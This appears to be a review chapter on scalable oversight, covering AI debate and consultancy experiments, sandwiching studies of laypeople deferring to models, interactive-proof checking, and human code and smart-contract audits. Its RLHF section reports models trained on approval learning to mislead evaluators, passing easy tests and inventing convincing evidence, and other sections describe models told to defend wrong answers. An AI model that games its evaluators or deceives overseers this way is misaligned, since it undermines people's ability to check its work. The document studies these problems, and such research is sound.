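Carro and colleagues had to create mistaken AI judges to test whether debate could correct them. They gave some models standing instructions to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft do not exist, and gave others the true belief. Average accuracy before the debate was then near 50%, as it was with people. After a debate, accuracy rose from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

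These numbers are hard to interpret. The instructions told the model to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may be unpersuaded, or it may just be staying in character. The researchers accept that some of the mixed results may come from the models trying to follow conflicting instructions.

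This also undermines the finding that extra AI judges did not help. The panels consisted of models with assigned beliefs, and in half of them the majority had the false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a vote after the debate was right 95% of the time when two judges had the true belief and 12% when two had the false one. The average was therefore bound to be near 50%, and it was 54%. Panels of seven scored 56%, but the researchers had also given them nearly even splits of true and false beliefs. The experiment shows that voting preserves an error that most of the panel shares, but it does not measure how often real AI judges share errors.

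In some panels the judges discussed the case before answering. Requiring copies of the same model to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned personal characteristics, such as a religion and a political party, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

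### Compared with no adviser at all

Debate can easily outperform a consultant who is wrong half the time. A harder test is whether it makes judges more accurate than they are on their own.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran this comparison on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and reading comprehension. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and the consultant, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones, all now long out of date. Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge.

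Without a text hidden from the judge, most of the benefit of debate disappeared. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone than with a debate. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the weakest judge could not follow the arguments well enough to benefit from them, and that the strongest was already as capable as the debaters. If so, debate helps when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow their arguments.

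The results for science debates fit this loosely. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models too far below it. But laypeople, who presumably know the least about these topics, gained from debate. People may be better than small models at following an argument even when they know fewer facts, so a single scale from weak to strong probably doesn't capture the difference between these judges. Kenton and colleagues also point out that developers train models to answer questions directly, and that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for the models.

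The same experiments included a more realistic adviser, which argued for whatever answer it thought was right. When it argued alone, this adviser convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge was much better at recognising when the adviser was wrong, and slightly worse at recognising when it was right. Developers who train a model on such a judge's approval would therefore risk reinforcing the model's honest mistakes if no opponent argues against it.

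### A critic has to be better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. In its version of debate, one copy of a strong model solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model, which sees the problem and the full solution, then judges whether the solution is right. Automated tests or a stored answer determine who was correct.

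They scored judges with macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can look good on plain accuracy. If *P* is the share of the judge's approvals that are correct and *R* is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves, F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for rejections. If the solver is right 61% of the time and the judge approves every solution, the judge has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

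With a critic, scores rose by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, and did not change for the other two. The judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairs, but not in the other two, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it.

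The way the judges used the criticism helps explain the first condition. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. If a judge in effect adopts the critic's verdict, the gain from debate is the critic's score minus the judge's score alone, so a critic no better than the judge cannot raise the judge's score. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that advantage was not enough for debate to help.

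The second condition is about whether the judge does its own checking. Without a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. The judges in the successful pairs checked at least 78% of the time in every format.

Elasky and colleagues give an example of each outcome in an online account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* In one programming problem, the solution had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The solver's program rejected only cases where *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, so *n* = 3 with *s* = 3 is impossible, yet the program does not reject it. The judge could not have been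 relied on to think of this test, but after reading the criticism it worked out the minimum for itself, tried those numbers and rejected the solution.

In the other example, the solver's program failed only when *n* was 0, and the critic said so. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, although the program had no such case, and confidently rejected the correct objection.

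An update in June 2026 added mathematics problems. The table compares the judge's macro-F1 when the judge sees only the solution, when the solver also argues for it, and when a critic takes part.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solver argues for it | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
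| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight pairings as successes for debate, because they compare the last column with the one before it. For gpt-oss on mathematics, however, the solver's arguments had lowered the judge's score, and debate only restored it to what the judge would have scored from the solution alone. If debate must also beat judging from the solution alone, it clearly helped in four of the eight. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found no meaningful gain from debate over consultancy with two weaker pairs of models.

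As in the debates about hidden stories, the critic's first message produced the whole improvement, and rebuttals added nothing. The judges also tended to go along with the critic when it was wrong. The judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 0.88 on programming problems when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of that drop must come from critics making their mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably often accepting the critic's verdict without checking it.

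Developers could measure in advance, on problems with known answers, whether a proposed critic is better than the restricted assistant and whether the assistant checks the critic's claims. But the critic would probably be another frontier model, and the assistant would tend to accept its verdict. The critic in these experiments had no reason to lie. One reader with experience of earlier debate experiments objected that the method was not really adversarial debate and looked more like "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. Their results are therefore evidence about catching honest errors in work that a program can check, but provide little evidence about misconduct.

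*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further by having two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. The weakest judge gained 6.3% over debate, while the two stronger judges did slightly worse. Very weak judges may find an agreed answer easier to follow than an argument. But two advisers who had agreed to deceive the judge would also present a consensus.

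### Non-programmers judging code

In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, researchers at New York University describe trying to create a real gap in skill between people and AI experts, an attempt they abandoned after two pilots. Five people who could not program saw a short piece of code, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the code would produce. They could use a search engine and had help from either AI debaters or a single AI consultant. If people who know nothing about programming could do this reliably, human experts might be able to supervise systems that understand things no human does.

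In the first pilot, which used easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. The researchers then switched to harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

Judges did slightly worse with debate than with consultancy, but ten sessions of each kind are far too few to show that debate was the cause, and the researchers did not see this as a negative result for debate. They were more worried by the high scores in consultancy. If the AI had been able to exploit its superior knowledge of code, it should often have fooled the judges when it was wrong, and their accuracy should have been low. It almost never fooled them, so the pilots could not show whether debate protects non-experts from a skilled deceiver.

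The lies were often very unconvincing. In one problem, a function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the text "Hello world", and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer, 1. When the judge asked for a justification, the consultant appealed to an abstract and metaphorical reading of the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy problems it sometimes switched to the right answer halfway through. It refused less often on harder problems, but on those the model defending the right answer also made many mistakes.

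The judges could also do more on their own than the design allowed for. One reported working through the computation by hand. Others caught debaters contradicting themselves, which takes no knowledge of programming. They rarely used the search engine, and some searched for the name of a variable, which the programmer had made up. Because they checked so little, they would probably not have caught a better liar who invented false but consistent rules for the programming language.

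The researchers concluded that experiments on overseeing much more capable systems need models that can lie well, and suggested training some to do so. Their validity check, that a lone dishonest expert must often succeed, is useful for other experiments too. The debates about COVID-19 pass it easily, since wrong advisers fooled judges 63% of the time. The debates about little-known science also pass, because people advised by the consultant did no better than chance. The hidden-story experiments fail, because judges rejected 87% of the GPT-4 consultants' wrong answers.

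## Laypeople working with an AI that knows more than they do

In most of these debates and consultancies, researchers told an expert which answer to defend. People who use AI for real work usually have the milder problem of noticing mistakes by an AI that is meant to give correct answers and does so more often than they would.

In 2021 Cotra proposed an experiment for this situation called sandwiching, in which a model does a task better than a group of non-experts but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by training it, rewording their requests or cross-examining it. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts score the result, ideally against a model they supervised themselves.

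Medical advice is the standard example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and bad advice from the internet. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. Experts don't help them because no human could fill that role if the model were better than everyone. But in the experiment, experts can still catch the non-experts' mistakes before they hurt anyone.

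### A first attempt

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version. Participants could only chat with the model, an Anthropic assistant that is now very old, and stored correct answers replaced the experts. One group answered four-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exams from high-school to professional level. The other answered QuALITY questions about stories, with five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it.

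| Who answers | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The pairs clearly beat both the people alone and the model alone. Participants also described checking the model in ways that sound like real oversight. They asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

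The results exclude the best participant in each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on the exams and the other 89% on the stories. Both had beaten the model, so they were not the non-experts the design requires, but excluding them also makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Participants were told the right answer after every question, unlike a real overseer, although their accuracy hardly improved over time. They were also overconfident. The group's combined confidence reached the maximum on 84 of the exam questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

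### Answering what you know and copying the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these data and found a less flattering explanation for the exam results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation also did worse. None of these patterns held for the story questions.

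This doesn't prove that questioning the model did harm, since people presumably talk longer about harder questions. But it fits a strategy in which people answer what they know and accept the model's answer to everything else without questioning it. That strategy relies on deference, which means accepting an answer because an expert gave it, without an independent check.

A rough calculation shows how well people could score by copying the model's answer whenever they didn't know their own. Working alone, people scored 57% on the exam, which is what someone would score by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing the rest (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25). If that person copied the model's answers instead of guessing, they would score about 76% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572), or 80% with the better-prompted model. The real pairs scored 75%. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72% or 77%, depending on the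 prompting, and the real pairs scored 77%. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions people can't answer as on the ones they can. It is probably less accurate on them, in which case the participants did add something, but not necessarily much.

If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and the model gets a share *m* right, this strategy beats the model alone by *k*(1 − *m*). With *k* at 43%, the advantage is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. These figures are generous because they assume that the person's knowledge and the model's are unrelated. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the person can contribute only by recognising bad answers, an ability these experiments barely tested.

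### Questions that people could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options. The model was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave a probability for each option, talked to an OpenAI chat model for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They could not look anything up. Half of them also read the model's argument for each option before the conversation.

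Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% that people would have scored by always copying the model. The group that saw arguments for both sides ended at 73% and the other group at 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy.

According to the published counts, the model was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants reached the right answer in 72 of those, a detection rate of 37.5%. Since overall accuracy was 71%, they must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The judges in the COVID-19 experiment did almost the same with a single adviser.

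Only 40 of the 72 were real catches, in which people noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by asking in several ways. In another 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, and the other 12 came from slips, prior knowledge, a forbidden outside source or apparent luck. The 40 real catches amount to about one in five of the model's errors. If the model had been consistently wrong, or had lied consistently, these people would have had no contradictions to find.

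These numbers also show why a weak overseer has trouble improving on a good model. On a two-option question, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. If the model is right a share *m* of the time, and the overseer has detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the pair is right *m*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *m*)*d* of the time. This exceeds *m* only if *d*/*f* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). If the model is right 75% of the time, the overseer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Participants were about twice as likely. If the model is right 95% of the time, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely.

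So deference is often the best way to get a high score, but someone who always defers won't find any of the model's errors. An auditor's job is to find those errors, and an auditor can pass a suspicious answer on for a closer look without having to replace it. For auditing, the first study's most encouraging result is that people who had read arguments for both options did significantly better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it agrees with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that an opponent mainly helps a judge recognise when an adviser is wrong.

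### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people more time and internet access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and recorded their screens. Half also got a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up to help them check its answer.

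One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 explained that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", and suggested looking up both words. A non-expert can check this crucial step in a minute with a dictionary. But experts thought that only about 40% of all the suggestions would steer a non-expert towards the answer.

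People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. In the first wave of participants, the list made results slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). In a second, smaller wave, where participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer, the list made no difference.

Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong and even when they stood to earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and someone who verifies those may come to trust the conclusion too. That is plausible, but questions that mislead GPT-4 may also be ones on which a web search turns up misleading material, in which case people would have drifted towards the wrong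 answer without GPT-4's influence.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing an AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, so on average GPT-4's advice seems to have added nothing to 20 minutes of searching. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4 to 6. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had the AI's help, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but these results suggest that seeing the AI's answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. Seeing the answer would also make their misses more correlated.

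As a simple precaution, overseers can record their own view before they see the expert's. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people work better with an AI if they attempt the problem first, and their own participants reported something similar. The precaution can't remove the bias completely, because an overseer can often guess what the model would say. For example, anyone who audits a frontier model for hidden goals knows the model will claim to have none, and probably also knows that it is usually right about other things.

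Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach an AI the best human methods, which is close to what the developers of a restricted assistant would want. After the first study, they showed the model each participant's conversations and told it to question itself the same way on 72 new questions. Nobody's method raised its accuracy by the 10 points needed for a bonus. The best method came very close, reaching 84.9% accuracy, apparently because long exchanges gave the model more chance to reconsider. After the second study, they trained GPT-4o on 72 records of research by the two top scorers, and it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

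### When training rewards approval

This section has so far covered models that have not adapted to their overseers, but in practice developers train models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. This training rewards any change that makes a wrong answer look right.

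Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much this matters with two small models. One answered two-option questions about QuALITY stories and wrote an argument for its choice. Its reward came from a predictor of human judgements, trained either on verdicts about this kind of argument or on general ratings of chatbots. The other wrote programs. The researchers had noticed that people checking a program wrote two or three simple tests for it, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in a stored set.

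Thirty-five freelancers evaluated the answers for the stories, with the text and three minutes. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the code, which they could run, and had ten minutes. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Reward based on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
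| Stories | Verdicts on similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Stories | General chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the stories, evaluators ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless.

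The trained models were harder to check. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student tried. Afterwards, a wrong program could pass all three to five of a student's tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of stored tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, but the student could not follow its nested loops. On the stories, the untrained model sometimes switched partway from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

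The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. The reward did imitate the students reasonably well, though, agreeing with their verdicts almost as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward rather than training itself.

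Nobody had asked these models to deceive anyone, so this falls somewhere between error and misconduct. A tool that reads a model's internal activity to detect misconduct did little better than guessing on these models, although it had almost perfectly identified the bad programs of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

A restricted assistant's detection rate can also go out of date. Developers might find that the assistant catches 70% of a frontier model's bad programs, as the students did at first. If they then use its verdicts as a reward, that figure will probably fall, and they will notice only if they retest the assistant on problems with known answers.

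### Many small checks

An overseer who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when checking parts is enough. They use an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier tests a much more powerful prover's claim by asking questions the prover cannot predict. The usual theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but their version allows for a human verifier who sometimes does.

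Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims is free of conflicts. The organiser turns the claim into a list of requirements, such as that Lee's two talks do not overlap. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Two things can let a false claim through:

- The check may miss the problem even when the organiser does it properly. Call the chance of this *q*. If one requirement in 100 is broken, *q* is 99%.
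- The organiser may do the check wrongly, for instance by misreading a time. Call the chance of this *e*, and assume the worst, that a botched check always passes.

A false claim fails a check only if the check would expose it and the person does the check correctly, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*). The claim therefore passes all *n* checks with probability at most [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)]^*n*. This bound holds however cleverly the AI answers, as long as *q* and *e* are upper limits for every answer it could give.

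More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the AI may give a useless reply or the person may make a mistake. If the person's total effort is fixed, each check also gets less attention. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that claims to have multiplied two large grids of numbers. Someone can redo the whole multiplication or run a quick random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. The table gives the results for the same total effort, using assumed figures for human reliability. The rows for four and six tests are partly calculated from the same assumptions.

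| Method | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random tests | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random tests | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only five tests would accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The margin is narrow and depends on the assumptions. Redoing the multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding.

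Random checks work much less well on the schedule. If one requirement in 100 is broken and the person does 90% of checks correctly, each check has less than a 1% chance of finding the problem. It would take 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Small checks work well on the multiplication because a single wrong number shows up in half of the possible tests. A single flaw planted in a large body of code is more like the broken requirement.

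The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and a check with a known chance of exposing it when false. Zhang and colleagues say that claims about how a program behaves on every input may not qualify, and alignment auditors care about many claims of that kind. Human reliability is also a problem, because the value of *e* must hold even if the AI words its replies to cause mistakes. An average from cooperative tests is therefore not enough, and Zhang and colleagues give proofs but no experiments on people.

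They do come with simulations in which one AI model questions another, usually stronger, model about its answer. The questioner could choose its own checks, so the guarantees do not apply to these simulations. The problems being answered came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is even harder. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the other model's first answer unchanged.

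| Questions | Answering model | Questioning model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

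Claude Haiku 4.5 was a useful but overcautious overseer on the first set of questions. On the harder set it was useless, accepting wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, even though it was questioning the same model. A detection rate measured on one set of problems may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on harder ones.

Zhang and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the GPQA questions and had it defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these, or 9% when they told Sonnet it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Both figures are lower than the 15% for honest mistakes, but this doesn't show that lies are easier to catch, because Sonnet lied about all 198 questions, including the easy ones, and made honest mistakes only on questions it found hard.

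## Security reviewers against skilled attackers

In the experiments described so far, an overseer's missed mistakes had little effect. They matter more in software security, because attackers look for the flaws that reviewers miss. The reviewers are usually about as skilled as the programmers whose work they check, so these cases show how much competent people miss in one another's work. A much weaker reviewer would presumably miss more, but these cases can't show how much more.

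### Controlled tests of code review

In one early test, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known weaknesses of three common types, and none of the developers found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real weaknesses also tended to report more that did not exist, so some of them probably did well partly because they were more willing to report a weakness.

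Reviewers find a weakness more easily if they have seen it before. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. They asked for an ordinary review, without mentioning security. There were two versions of the code, and both failed to check something a user had typed in. One had a weakness that textbooks use as a standard example, and the other accepted a negative number of days.

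Of the 80 people who got the textbook weakness, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who got the other weakness, only 14 (21%) found it, although a programmer could fix both in much the same way. The second group does not seem to have been less careful, because 56% of them found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, compared with 49% of the first group.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 60 still did not find it. A general warning was not enough for most people, though some of the 60 may not have tried very hard the second time.

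In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants different instructions for reviewing 160 lines of code that registered a website's users. The code could write users' private details to an error log, and it protected passwords with an outdated method. One group got no special instructions, and the researchers told everyone else to look for security problems. Some of them also got a checklist, with either 22 questions or only the seven relevant to this code.

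| Instructions | People | Found the problem with the log | Found the problem with passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A reviewer's average chance of finding each weakness rose from 12% to 54% with the instruction alone. That is about four and a half times the original probability; the eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is in the odds. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both included questions about the two weaknesses.

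Many people who got no special instructions had not been thinking about security. One reported "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Another assumed that somebody else would assess security separately. The only one of the 33 who noticed the problem with the log worked at a bank that warned its staff about this kind of mistake. Among people who got the security instruction but still missed the password problem, the usual explanation was that they did not know enough.

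Participants in both online experiments were volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity, and most people who opened the second experiment never finished it. Professional auditors may well do better. The comparison between instructions is more reliable than the detection rates themselves, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. But the instruction may also have made reviewers raise more false alarms, which detection rates do not measure.

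An AI auditor's developers could easily prevent this sort of inattention by telling it what to look for and perhaps running a separate review for each type of problem. That would not help with problems that nobody thought to list or that the auditor would not recognise.

### Why experienced reviewers might miss more

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must review every change. Reviewers tended to catch flaws that were visible within a few lines of code. They more often missed flaws that they could find only by running the program or understanding a larger part of it, and flaws in changes that affected many directories.

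More surprisingly, flaws were more likely to get through when the reviewer had done more reviews. Experience may make people complacent, or the busiest reviewers may have less time for each change. But experienced reviewers probably also get the most difficult and sensitive changes. The statistical model adjusts for some signs of difficulty, such as the number of directories, but it can't adjust for how subtle a flaw was.

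The way the researchers selected reviews could also produce this result. They found successful reviews by searching the comments for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit" and then checking the results by hand, so they would not have counted an experienced reviewer who asked for a fix without using any of these words. They found failures by starting from security bugs that developers had later fixed and tracing each one back to the change that introduced it. People probably search hardest for bugs in the most important parts of the system, where experienced reviewers may do more of the reviewing. If so, experienced reviewers' misses are more likely to be found.

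The finding that longer reviews were more likely to have caught a flaw has a similar problem. Catching a flaw itself makes a review longer, because the author has to fix the code and submit it again, so the finding doesn't show that giving reviewers more time would help them catch more flaws.

The 58% share of successful reviews is not a detection rate, because Paul and colleagues collected the successful and unsuccessful reviews separately, and neither group includes flaws that nobody has found yet. The study is weak evidence that experience does harm, but together with the test of 30 developers, it is better evidence that experience is a poor substitute for measuring how many planted flaws a reviewer can find.

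### Audits of programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program that can hold digital money and pay it out automatically. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Groups of these programs provide services such as lending and currency exchange without a bank. Payments are irreversible, so a thief who exploits a flaw can usually keep the money.

This makes smart contracts a hard test of auditors. A thief may attack as soon as the program opens to the public, and a large theft from a public ledger is hard to hide. We therefore soon learn about some of the flaws that auditors missed, although a project that nobody has robbed may still have flaws.

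The auditor is usually a firm working for a fixed fee. Its staff read the code, scan it with automated tools and run it in a controlled setting. They also consider whether users could profit by abusing the rules. The developers fix the problems the auditor reports, and the auditor tests the program again. This takes weeks or sometimes months. Auditors need no licence and have no generally accepted standard to follow.

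Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 audit reports and records of more than 300 security breaches for *Auditing Smart Contracts*. Their main analysis covers 4,108 projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% had hired an auditor before launch. Only 4% of the projects suffered a breach within six months of launch, but nearly 80% of the breaches happened in that period.

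Landsman and colleagues found that audited projects had about 35% higher odds of a breach than unaudited ones, after adjusting for the features they could measure. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. For projects audited by the leading firms, the odds were about 45% higher. The audits may not have caused these differences.

This is probably because riskier projects buy more audits. Projects are more likely to hire an auditor if they hold more money, rely on data from outside the blockchain, or run on several blockchains. Each of these can also make a project a more attractive target or easier to attack. Landsman and colleagues compare audits to police stations, which are more common in neighbourhoods with more crime but do not cause it.

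### Separating the audit from the risk

To deal with this selection problem, Landsman and colleagues matched audited projects with similar unaudited ones. Breaches did not differ significantly between the two groups. The margin of error runs from about an 18% reduction in the odds of a breach to a 62% increase, so a large average benefit looks unlikely. But researchers can match projects only on recorded features. A team may buy an audit because it privately worries about its code, and the data would not show that worry.

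They therefore also used an instrument, a factor that changes how many projects buy an audit but doesn't otherwise affect breaches. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check that a project had had an independent code audit. Afterwards, projects governed by their users' votes became 11 percentage points more likely to get one, relative to other projects. If audits prevent breaches, these projects should have had relatively fewer of them. Landsman and colleagues found no significant effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

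An auditor could find real flaws and still fail to prevent a theft, because a thief may need only one flaw that the auditor missed. If a program has ten serious flaws and the auditor has an independent 90% chance of catching each, the auditor will miss at least one about 65% of the time.

Better auditors may still help. Landsman and colleagues call an auditor top-tier if it was among the three largest by market share over the previous six months, which is a measure of popularity rather than skill. After a standard correction for selection, they found no significant difference in breaches between clients of top-tier and smaller firms, but they did find fewer breaches after top-tier audits in two instrumental-variable tests.

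One of these tests used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Afterwards, projects with public code repositories became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor, presumably because their programmers could now check more of the code themselves. These projects also had relatively more breaches, and the paper's explanation is that fewer of them had top-tier audits.

This test works only if ChatGPT did not affect the projects' security in any other way, which is hard to believe. The test underestimates the value of a top-tier audit if ChatGPT helped programmers find their own bugs, and overestimates it if ChatGPT encouraged careless programming or helped thieves study public code. The paper's text also reports smaller losses after top-tier audits, but the effect on losses is not statistically significant in this test.

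The other test used differences between blockchains in how much users take part in governing projects. It again found fewer breaches after top-tier audits, and also smaller losses. Overall, the evidence that top-tier audits help is suggestive, but it depends on which statistical method one trusts.

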